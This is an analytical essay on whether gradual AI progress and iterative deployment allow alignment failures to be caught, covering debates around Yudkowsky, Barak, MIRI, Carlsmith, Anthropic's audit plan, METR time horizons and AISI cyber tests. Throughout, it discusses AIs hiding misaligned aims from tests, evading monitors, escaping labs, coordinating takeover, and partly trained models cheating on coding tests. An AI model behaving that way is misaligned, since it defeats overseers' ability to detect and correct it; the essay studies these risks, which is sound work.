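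Soares's "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's capabilities will at some point start to work far outside the situations it was trained in, while its alignment will not. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky supports this idea by arguing that training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing comparable corrects a goal that fits the developers' wishes in every case they test and departs from them elsewhere. He also thinks that general problem-solving has a relatively simple core, which training tends to find, and he sees no similar core for alignment. He concludes that capabilities "generalize further than alignment" once they begin to generalise far.

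The word "sharp" suggests a jump in how widely a system's abilities apply, which would be a discontinuity in capability. The underlying asymmetry doesn't require a jump, because the gap between capabilities and alignment could widen a little with each generation. But a slowly widening gap would probably show signs in deployed systems, and iterative deployment is a reasonable way to look for them. The evidence for the asymmetry is also thin. Yudkowsky relies on human evolution, the one known case of an optimisation process that produced general intelligence, but nobody was inspecting early humans and retraining them, as developers do with AI.

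### Yudkowsky's exchange with Barak

In the comments under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky answered Barak's case for gradual progress. He wrote that continuous motion from one side of the gap to the other "does not change the need to generalize across them". He complained that some readers take this as a claim about sudden takeoff or a single dominant AI, however he phrases it.

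Barak replied that Yudkowsky seemed to assume people could learn nothing useful from failures that fall short of killing everyone. Another reader called this a straw man because the book acknowledges that earlier lessons help. As that reader described the dispute, Barak wants to learn from problems A, B and C how to solve a separate problem D, an AI that tries to take over once it can win. Barak rejected this description because he expects a long series of problems in which developers only ever have to take the next step.

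This isn't reassuring, because the steps aren't all alike, and at one of them the new system can win for the first time. Everything developers know about their methods comes from systems that couldn't win, and if the methods fail at this step, nobody gets to improve them for the next. Yudkowsky is right that the methods still need to generalise, but that doesn't make generalising hard. As another commenter observed, a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. One reader told Barak that he seemed to accept the need to generalise and was arguing that people could meet it, which looks like a fair description.

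Barak answered the story about Bob by saying that there would be many generations of Bobs. One might be the real mayor of a town, a later one might run a province, and each would have to seem perfectly helpful until people made the last one dictator of the world. This is a better test than a mock dictatorship because a mayor has real power to abuse. But a mayor can't take over the country, so a patient Bob could behave well in that job and wait for more power.

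How much people learn from the earlier Bobs depends on when AIs become good at hiding. One commenter described a pessimistic case in which AIs above capability level X can reliably conceal their aims, AIs can collectively take over at level Y, and Y is far above X. Researchers could then study scheming (an AI hiding misaligned aims) only below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. Even just below X, schemers would be hard to detect, so a method that seemed to have cured one might only have made it better at hiding. In this case smooth progress between X and Y wouldn't help. But if Y is below X, clumsy schemers would probably give themselves away before AIs could take over. An AI might also attempt a takeover early, with only a 10% chance of success, if it expected more powerful AIs to come later and thought this was its best chance. Its failure would serve as a warning.

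Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the harder things to study, but still expected current models to yield useful insights, perhaps including that the problem is getting worse. He objected that the example with the 23% threshold involves an AI that cares only about taking over. A researcher who co-wrote a scheming study Barak had cited was less hopeful. This researcher expected observed misbehaviour to fall to zero, which would look like progress, as models get better at recognising tests and companies train them against the misbehaviour they see.

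Barak also asked what evidence from current AIs would change his opponents' expectations. One participant said their expectations would shift substantially, though probably not their overall conclusion, with either near-zero failure rates on alignment tests within a model's abilities or a complete human understanding of how the smallest version of GPT-2 works. So Barak's complaint that no evidence could move the other side is too strong for at least some of its members.

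The supplement has a parable for people who think the accumulated evidence should be enough. Aliens offer Earth great wealth for one interstellar delivery and will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Earth's scientists have just discovered Newton's mechanics and have used it to make an enormous number of successful predictions, but they would still fail because the theory breaks down near the speed of light. Their only warnings would be small anomalies, such as an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit.

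The parable works only because the aliens allow no slower deliveries first. Newton's formula understates an object's momentum by about 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light, 13% at half and 56% at nine tenths. A series of ever faster probes would reveal the error while it was still small, which is roughly what Barak expects with AI. The argument about incentives is a better objection to his view, because an AI, unlike a probe, might have a reason to hide its errors from the people who deployed it.

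### MIRI's response to OpenAI's document

Harlan Stewart makes three charges against OpenAI in a response to the March 2025 document, published in MIRI's single-author series. The first concerns the word "continuous". Forecasters usually call progress continuous when a new result fits the trend they would have extrapolated from earlier ones, and such progress can be extremely fast. Stewart suspects that OpenAI uses the word to mean "slow and gradual", because it treats continuity as a reason for optimism about trial and error. Yet OpenAI also expects a future that differs from today's world more than today's world differs from that of the 1500s. Stewart calls this combination doublespeak.

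The document supports most of this charge. OpenAI's argument depends on people having enough time between systems, but it gives no rate for future progress and writes only that AI has been growing in usefulness "steadily over the years". Stewart overstates his case when he describes OpenAI as predicting that centuries of change will take place in a few years. The document says only that AGI's transformative impact will start within a few years, which would also fit a transition that took decades. He also suggests that OpenAI needed a change of mind to justify its own decisions, but that is a guess about motive, which the text can't settle.

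Stewart also accuses OpenAI of using uncertainty to justify carrying on. The first principle on OpenAI's list is "Embracing uncertainty", which it explains as learning from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". Stewart takes this to imply that the only meaningful evidence comes from companies that keep building frontier models. His counterexample is the principle that more intelligent minds have a powerful strategic advantage over less intelligent ones. He thinks the last 50,000 years of life on Earth support it, and that nobody has to build a superintelligence to test it further. He compares OpenAI's language with advertisements from the tobacco industry in 1954 and Mobil in 1997, which stressed what scientists did not yet know.

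The phrase "rather than just" allows for theory, so OpenAI doesn't quite claim what Stewart attributes to it. Unlike those advertisers, OpenAI also lists the harms its own product might do. But Stewart is right about how OpenAI uses its uncertainty, because OpenAI never presents it in the document as a reason to wait before building a more capable system.

Stewart is mostly right about omissions, too. The document refers to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" but never mentions extinction, although OpenAI had promised in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* to act as if the risks were existential. It calls for secure containment of autonomous systems but leaves out Altman's 2015 doubt that measures such as keeping AI on isolated computers would work for anything except accidental errors. Stewart is less convincing about the AI-written critiques that OpenAI cites as a method that scales. He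 objects that the research came out a year before OpenAI admitted that its techniques would not scale to superintelligence. But OpenAI was referring to techniques limited by people's ability to supervise AI, and the critiques are an attempt to raise that limit, though they may not raise it far enough.

The remaining charge is that OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof by relying on an unproven plan to use more intelligent AI to help align superintelligence. Stewart distinguishes the threshold at which an AI could solve alignment from the one at which it could cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows where these thresholds are or how far apart they are, if at all. If an AI becomes dangerous before it can help, the plan could be lethal. Stewart argues that a company that expects to build something far more intelligent than people, without knowing how to control it, must show that it will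 not kill everyone.

OpenAI accepts part of the burden for individual releases by setting deployment criteria and testing models beforehand. Stewart's charge is stronger than Brundage's similar one because it is about the strategy as a whole. OpenAI is already acting on its plan and offers to update its approach if the evidence it gathers counts against it, but that offer helps little if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe.

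### What the objection still has to show

To defeat the case for iterative deployment, critics need to show that there is a point of no return, that people could not recognise it beforehand, and that lessons learned before it would not hold afterwards. According to a December 2025 article in Lawfare, the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book remains unproven because they had not conclusively settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system.

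The existence of a point of no return is the easiest of these to defend. When a reader pressed Barak on it, he said that "takeover" lumps together capabilities that will probably arrive at different times. But he agreed that if AI became deeply integrated into infrastructure and all the models suddenly acted maliciously, they could do any amount of damage, quite possibly up to extinction. The boundary may well be a broad band in which some takeover attempts would fail. Those failures could serve as warnings, though people would be lucky to survive several attempts.

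Critics have a harder time showing that nobody could recognise the danger in advance. If developers could measure how close they were to it, as reactor operators can, they could stop and wait for a better theory. Adler considers a scheme that detects failed alignment early and switches the AI off before it can escape. He thinks the scheme would have to work on the first try that mattered, but he is torn, because he feels it should be possible to add some robustness this way. His doubt is reasonable, because developers don't need to know the exact level at which a system could take over if they can show that theirs is far too weak to do so, which is easier.

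Whether the lessons would fail is the most open of the three questions. A change in conditions is a reason to doubt them, but how much depends on facts about AI that comparisons with dictators and space probes can't supply. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on the same dispute, points out that gradual progress implies intermediate systems, such as AIs that try to deceive but are bad at it, and that these would ease the problem of having to succeed on the first try. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die, so their argument requires the lessons from such systems to fail almost without exception.

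A critic of OpenAI can rely on a much weaker claim. Adler isn't certain that the book's arguments are correct, but he considers even a 1–2% chance of extinction an outlandish risk to tolerate if anyone can reduce it. By that standard, OpenAI would have to show that its lessons from deployment almost certainly carry over, but its own document describes them as "useful but not definitive".

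## Views on which gradual progress helps but does not suffice

Some people accept that certain failures would be irrecoverable and still think that gradual progress improves the odds of avoiding them. Collier took this position in her answer to *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She claimed there is a pretty strong argument that people might be fine because progress is gradual, not that they definitely will be. She thinks people get more than one shot, though that depends on what counts as a shot.

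### Carlsmith's four kinds of critical try

Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that facing a first critical try means little by itself. Drinking a bottle of water is a critical try in the sense that the drinker couldn't learn from being poisoned, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. People also get some hard things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about AI is that no such practice will teach people enough, which is a separate claim from saying that a first critical try exists.

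He ties the phrase to a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to disempower humanity. The first critical try is then the first time that people's survival depends on what AIs choose to do rather than on what they are able to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four types of advantage:

| Type | What it means | Can people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Yes, and they should try to |
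| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over together and is able to coordinate | Harder, and likely to arise eventually if development continues unabated |
| Short-term correlation | AIs that each sought power within a short period, without coordinating, would disempower nearly everyone | Harder still |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Easier than the short-term type |

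The usual story about a first critical try involves one AI gaining a unilateral advantage. Carlsmith thinks people might never face that test if power stays spread out and defences keep improving, so that the rest of the world can always resist any one AI. An intelligence explosion would make this much harder, because one system could become far more capable than the others.

The obvious way to restrain one AI is to use others. People may need a superintelligent defender against a superintelligent hacker, or an AI overseer for an assistant whose work they can't follow. If only agents B, C and D can stop agent A, the four may be able to take over together. This doesn't strictly follow, because the agents might have no unmonitored way to communicate. People could also rely on non-agentic AI or on tools whose properties they can verify. Carlsmith wants more research on preventing AIs from coordinating,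 though he doubts that prevention would work against highly superintelligent agents.

Cutting off communication between AIs wouldn't prevent the correlated cases. One AI might escape from a laboratory and start copying itself, and another might do the same in a different country without knowing about the first. All AIs are very unlikely to do this at the same instant by chance, but a war could lead many to try at once, and one visible attempt could prompt others. If the attempts came six months apart, people would have more time to deal with the first before the second began. Learning from failures suits this type best of the four.

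Carlsmith's analysis complicates Barak's hope that many AI copies from several companies would expose a hidden tendency. Having many AIs is a reasonable defence against any one of them, but having more of them and using them throughout the economy both increase their collective power. Gradual progress could therefore remove the test that people usually have in mind and still leave a collective one. Carlsmith doesn't estimate how hard the collective test would be to pass.

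### Help from intermediate systems

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He has some sympathy for the claim that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. But he expects that the world will have changed by the time it arrives, and that researchers will already have used powerful AIs for some time and seen them take unintended actions with noticeably bad results. The book's conclusion requires that these changes don't matter, and Shlegeris complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no support for this.

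In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, Shlegeris explained why the differences might matter. AIs may start plotting against people at one level of capability and become able to win at another. If plotting starts much later than the ability to win, people will have AIs that are more capable than they are, aren't plotting, and can help with alignment. If it starts much earlier, researchers can study it in AIs too weak to be dangerous and see which remedies work. The worst case is that the two levels nearly coincide, and Shlegeris sees no strong argument that they will. Another participant replied that if plotting starts much earlier, the weak AIs researchers study will be very different from the strong ones they worry about.

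Yudkowsky answered with a made-up example in which two dozen things change between the AIs that people can safely study and the AIs that can kill them. Researchers notice early signs of 12, foresee another 6 and reproduce them on purpose, and miss the last 6. If those 6 break a third of the solutions, he said, everyone dies. Shlegeris saw no reason to expect so many changes, and another reader thought two-thirds of the solutions could be plenty if there were enough redundancy. That is true only if the surviving solutions cover the problems whose own solutions broke.

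The philosopher Will MacAskill centers his criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on intermediate AI systems. Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MacAskill responded below the post. He thinks people should ask whether humans can align or control an AI slightly weaker than AGI, then whether humans and that AI can together align or control AGI, and so on for each stronger system. He considers it a mistake to ask instead whether humans can align a strong superintelligence.

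MacAskill describes the risk of AI takeover as high but not extremely high, perhaps 1% to 40%, and his own range for existential risk from AI is 1–10%. He expects AI to speed up AI research massively and calls this the key challenge. His best guess is that fully automated research would produce three to five years of progress in one year, and he gives a 10–20% chance to a much larger acceleration. Even on his best guess, a step that now takes a year would take about two and a half to four months, leaving little time to study each AI before the next arrives. MacAskill says that the option to slow down would be "extremely valuable", but he leans slightly towards thinking that faster progress at present is good, because the acceleration would then begin while a shortage of computing power limited it more, and because society would take notice earlier.

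Bensinger had read MacAskill as asking governments to sit back, which MacAskill denied. They still disagree about how much the extra time would help. Bensinger compares gradual progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. If people ask an AI to help with alignment, he expects it to be stumped, work against them, mislead them with confident mistakes, or visibly get nowhere. He thinks an AI too weak to notice that its own preferences conflict with human flourishing is probably too weak to do alignment research.

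MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all this work, including the work done by AI, would be insufficient. A reader asked in reply why anyone should be confident that it would be enough. Both questions are fair. MacAskill has a good argument against near-certain doom, but it doesn't show that a company is justified in proceeding.

### The problem of trusting the first helper

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a post by a different critic of the book, describes in more detail how AIs might align their successors. In one version, developers build an AI as trustworthy as the best people alive and ask it to solve the rest of the problem. Ten thousand copies running at ten times human speed could do far more research in months than the whole field has done so far. But they would do most of it in parallel. Each copy would get only ten months of consecutive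 thought per month, which might be too little if some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Readers also objected that an AI this trustworthy would already be a solution to alignment.

The second version requires less trust. Developers train agents on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, a level at which they can still check that the agents follow instructions. They then ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks. That system builds the next, so no AI would ever have to align one far more intelligent than itself. Weaker AIs could supervise a stronger one, for example by having many 12-month agents work together to grade one 24-month agent, or by testing it on hard forecasting questions about past events with the answers hidden.

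Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be more capable than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should trust such an AI before solving alignment. The post's writer thinks that AIs trusted with one-year research tasks would be enough. The writer expects an AI trained to follow instructions on such tasks to keep following them on similar ones, but admits that it might not if early human-level AIs scheme by default.

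An AI helping with alignment research could fail even if it is honest. Developers can check whether an AI cheated on a programming task by altering the tests, but they can't easily check whether a change it proposes will make its successor more obedient or just better at avoiding oversight. One reader recalled an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because this fooled the human graders. An argument for an AI's safety could fool experts in a similar way. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI helpers with no intention of sabotage could still produce safety cases that lead researchers to trust a badly misaligned AI.

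Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* notes that people can evaluate work by judging the output or the process that produced it, and that they usually do both. With alignment research, they may be unable to recognise a good result, and would then have to trust the AI that produced it. In August 2026, Anthropic described trying automated research on failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It contrasted these with tasks that people find hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Success on the measurable problems is useful, but people would most need a trustworthy helper for the tasks that are hard to supervise.

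The evidence from current models is also limited. Leike, who remains optimistic, said in January 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, which quotes him, concluded that nobody could yet trust AI systems to align their successors.

The reply to MacAskill is partly right. Small steps make each leap shorter, but people must still trust the first helper before they can check everything it does, and mistakes may accumulate after that. Ten doublings would turn 12-month tasks into thousand-year ones. If each handover had an independent 2% chance of passing on a hidden flaw, ten handovers would have about an 18% chance of passing on at least one. Optimists expect each generation to find its predecessor's mistakes. Mowshowitz worries that the AIs will at best preserve the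 understanding they started with, and may lose some of it with each handover.

### Mowshowitz on deciding when to stop

Mowshowitz nevertheless supported OpenAI's policy in March 2025. He thought making models available, with proper precautions, did more good than harm "at the current margins". He regarded this as essentially a coincidence, because he believed OpenAI deployed models mainly for business reasons. Those reasons would presumably remain if the safety argument stopped applying.

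He expects it to stop because of what he calls phase changes, steps between models at which existing precautions either fail or no longer fit the threat. A phase change doesn't require an instant jump to AGI. He thought GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 were all plausible past examples. He worries most about a step at which alignment methods fail just as the model becomes capable enough for the failure to be dangerous. He thinks the two will quite likely happen together, since greater capability is a major cause of both.

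Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment is good only if developers also use it "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI's document describes each failure as a lesson for the next system, while Mowshowitz wants some failures to count against building or releasing the next system at all. The difference is large in practice, because if a company can treat every bad result as a lesson, no result would make it stop.

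Mowshowitz also distinguishes open iterative deployment, in which a developer publishes the model itself, from closed deployment, in which the developer keeps control of it. He thinks closed deployment can be far more aggressive and still responsible, because the developer can withdraw the model. But a very capable model might escape or stop its developer from withdrawing it, and closed deployment would then be no easier to undo than publication. Competitors may also use a closed model's answers to train their own models.

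Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the time that people will have with AIs of roughly human ability "a major source of hope". Even months could help a lot if people used them well. But he thinks that what people now call slow progress is still so fast that it effectively leaves only one try. That try would come after many clear warnings, which he says people are ignoring. On this view, the value of gradual progress depends on whether people act on the warnings it provides.

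### Anthropic's plan to catch and repair misalignment

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a strategy for early AGI based on finding and correcting mistakes. The name refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers would audit a model with many methods during training and look for the cause of any warning sign. They would then go back to an earlier stage of training, change what seemed to have caused the problem, and try again. Once developers found no more warning signs in the audits, they would gradually deploy the model inside and outside the company, keep monitoring it, and look for the cause of any new warnings.

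Anthropic hypothesizes that this process will probably end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model with no remaining warning signs is very likely to be aligned. The hypothesis requires at least one known method to expose any early AGI misaligned enough to do unrecoverable harm before it does that harm. No single method is reliable enough, but Anthropic thinks half a dozen good ones together should be. To evade them all, an AI of roughly human ability would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal states, and tell real opportunities from artificial ones.

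In 2025 Anthropic knew of essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing would clearly have missed. That is encouraging, though there may be cases that researchers never noticed. Anthropic had already used the method on a small scale with Claude 3.7. Partly trained versions cheated on coding tasks, and changes to the training partially fixed this.

How much protection several checks provide depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose that each of six checks misses a misaligned model 30% of the time. About one such model in 1,400 will pass all six if the failures are independent, but 30% will pass if every check misses the same models. Mowshowitz expects a crisis to look more like the second case, because the skills that get an AI past one safeguard mostly get it past the others. Anthropic proposes to investigate this by having researchers who know all the checks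 build a misaligned model to evade them. Success would show that the checks are inadequate, but failure would be only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many other ways.

Repetition is also dangerous because each time developers retrain a model until the warnings disappear, they select slightly for models that can evade the checks. Anthropic thought that developers with excellent, varied checks might repeat the process thousands of times, but that with only two or three checks, even a handful of rounds might be too many. Repetition would be risky even without this selection. Using the same 30% figure, if every retrained model were misaligned, there would be a 38% chance that at least one passed two independent checks within five rounds. With six checks, the chance would be only 7% after 100 rounds but about 50% after 1,000, so thousands of rounds would require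 better checks than these.

Anthropic names other ways the plan could fail. Tests can't sharply separate honest errors from deliberate bad behaviour, so experts would have to judge which is which. Each repair might mean throwing away part of an expensive training run, and competitors and regulators would have to leave developers enough time to make it. If repairs kept failing in the same way, Anthropic would change its plans and try to explain why alignment seemed intractable.

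The strategy is also limited because existing methods may no longer align AIs once they are substantially better than people at reasoning, and such AIs may get around the checks in ways no human tester would think of. Anthropic hopes that early AGI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then, but that again depends on having systems people can trust.

### Conditions that evidence could test

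In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith summarizes what these views require. At every stage, developers must be able to handle the most capable systems safely, either by improving safety fast enough or by holding back capabilities until safety catches up. This requirement breaks down into four conditions, which are easier to refute than to confirm because no safe test can give an AI a real opportunity to take over.

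1. Developers can repair a failure before the next large step in capability. The relevant comparison is between the time they need to find a fault, fix it and check the fix, and the time before a substantially more capable model comes into use.
2. Dangerous tendencies become visible while people can still correct them. Researchers can plant misaligned models to measure how often the checks miss them, and whether different checks miss the same ones. A serious fault that appears in use after every check found nothing counts against this condition.
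3. Repairs still work in the next system, and AI helpers give sound advice about it. Developers can keep some tests out of training and run them on the successor. They can also give the helpers alignment problems with hidden answers, or safety arguments that contain deliberate errors.
4. Developers stop when the warnings require it. To make this testable, they have to publish in advance the results that would halt training, internal use or release, and let outsiders check what happens when those results occur.

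## Is AI progress continuous in the way the argument needs?

Whether developers can repair a failure before the next large step in AI capability depends on how large the steps are and how quickly they come. OpenAI said in 2025 that progress is continuous. But people use "continuous" to mean at least four things, and most of the evidence bears on only one.

### Four meanings of "continuous"

Forecasters such as the research group AI Impacts call progress continuous when it stays on trend. If an ability has grown tenfold every year, another year of tenfold growth counts as continuous.

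In everyday speech the word suggests slow progress, and Stewart accused OpenAI of confusing the two meanings in MIRI's response.

"Continuous" can also mean that each release is a small step up from the last. The size of that step depends on the company's release schedule as well as the technology. If an ability doubles every seven months and a company releases a model every two years, the ability grows nearly elevenfold between models, even though the trend is unbroken.

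Finally, successive systems might keep failing in similar ways, so a developer who has dealt with one model's faults could recognise and fix the next model's.

OpenAI's argument for learning from deployment depends on each model being a small step from the last and failing in similar ways. A large step makes the current model a poor guide to its successor, and even a small step can introduce a fault that nobody has prepared for if the kinds of failure change. Progress doesn't have to stay on trend, because developers could learn from an erratic series of models as long as each was close to the one before. Slow progress matters most for OpenAI's separate argument about adaptation, though developers also need time to fix the problems they find.

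A steady trend in test scores is weaker support for OpenAI's continuity assumption than it looks, because it shows only that progress on those tests has been predictable. Measuring how much models improve from one release to the next also requires the release dates. Even with those dates, the scores don't show what the models do when they fail.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of the trend come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time.

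METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of a few very slow attempts. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that scored by exploiting the test. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In one common form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is half, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

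The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

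A forecaster who extended the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have predicted about six hours by November 2026, less than a quarter of what METR found. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but it shows that whether progress is "on trend" depends on which trend a forecaster picks. Kwa and colleagues had noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, and a forecaster who gave more weight to the recent models would have come much closer. Progress on these tasks looks like a smooth curve that got steeper, which people can call continuous only if they are flexible about which past data they extrapolate from.

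The tasks are also much tidier than most work: self-contained, clearly specified, and scorable by a computer. The people whose times METR uses know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Somebody already familiar with the work might need far less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

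Horizons vary widely across other fields. METR (2026) reported in January that they were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

METR's measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. The version of the test that METR (2026) introduced that same month included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long the rest would take. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives one model's plausible range as 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its task set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

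In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will transform the world. Among other things, he objects that few of the tasks penalize mistakes, and that METR took its human completion times from a small, biased sample of its peers. These are good reasons to distrust the level of the horizon, but weaker reasons to distrust the doubling time. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, correcting the error would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would be wrong if that factor grew with task length, which is possible because METR relied on estimates for the longest tasks.

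### From doubling times to releases

An example shows why the doubling time matters so much for iterative deployment. Suppose a warning sign appears two doublings before an ability becomes dangerous, the developer releases a new model every three months, and each complete repair takes four months. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real values and a time horizon doesn't measure danger.

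| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time between warning and danger | 14 months | 7.2 months |
| New models in that time | Between four and five | Between two and three |
| Growth in ability from one model to the next | 35% | 78% |
| Complete repairs, one after another | Three | One |

Growth is continuous in both cases, without jumps. But the developer in the faster case has time for only one complete repair, so that repair has to work.

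Small steps help only if there is enough time between them to learn something. The developer could make the steps smaller by releasing a model every month. That would give it seven releases between warning and danger, but people would use each one for only a month before the next arrived, and the single repair would still take four months.

The example also assumes that the developer notices and understands the warning as soon as it appears. If that takes three months, the developer in the faster case has 4.2 months left, barely enough for one repair.

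### How smooth gains produce abrupt results

Researchers argued in 2022 and 2023 about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks, some as simple as adding three-digit numbers, on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

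Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. When Schaeffer's team gave models partial credit in arithmetic, the scores rose smoothly with model size.

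If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10. That is about 0.1% when *p* is 50%, 11% when it is 80%, and 60% when it is 95%. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore looks like a long period of no progress followed by a sudden jump when only whole answers are scored.

Wei and colleagues had acknowledged that strict scoring could have this effect, so the two sides disagreed less than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding is mildly good news for OpenAI, because a developer who measures how well a model does the parts of a dangerous task may be able to anticipate when it will manage the whole task. But many harms are all or nothing, such as a network takeover that fails if the attacker completes only 31 of the 32 necessary steps.

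The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, with exactly that many steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April 2026, averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The average rose by only six steps, but the number of complete attacks went from none to three. If the steps were independent, a model with a 90% chance of completing each step would finish about 3% of its attacks, and one with a 99% chance would finish 72%. Real attackers can retry a failed step or look for a way around it, so the calculation only illustrates the effect.

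METR's averages can similarly hide abrupt gains on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its roughly even success rate therefore came mostly from tasks it always passed or always failed, not from an even chance on each one. Individual tasks can go from impossible to routine within a model or two, even while the average improves gradually.

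### The simulated network that fell between models

AISI reported the most abrupt result so far in December 2026. It had spent five months building a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth run, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

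Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The models started with a machine on the network but no login details, and had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network. AISI gave them this objective but no hints, and hadn't planted a route for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

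Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked the latest security updates, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

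These conditions limit what anyone can conclude about real networks. They matter less for comparing the models, unless the router mistake created a shortcut that a model either finds or misses. In that case, the mistake may have made the change look more abrupt than it would have been on the network AISI intended.

Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show a large difference of degree. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

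| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

By this measure, GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability differed from GPT-5.6 Sol's only in degree. It was roughly two to four times as successful wherever either model succeeded at all, and on Zero Energy this increase accompanied a change from never succeeding to always succeeding. Anyone who had followed the argument about emergent abilities would expect this. It is still a problem for a developer who hopes the model now in use will show what the next one can do, because GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failures on this test gave no sign that GPT-6 Astra would succeed every time.

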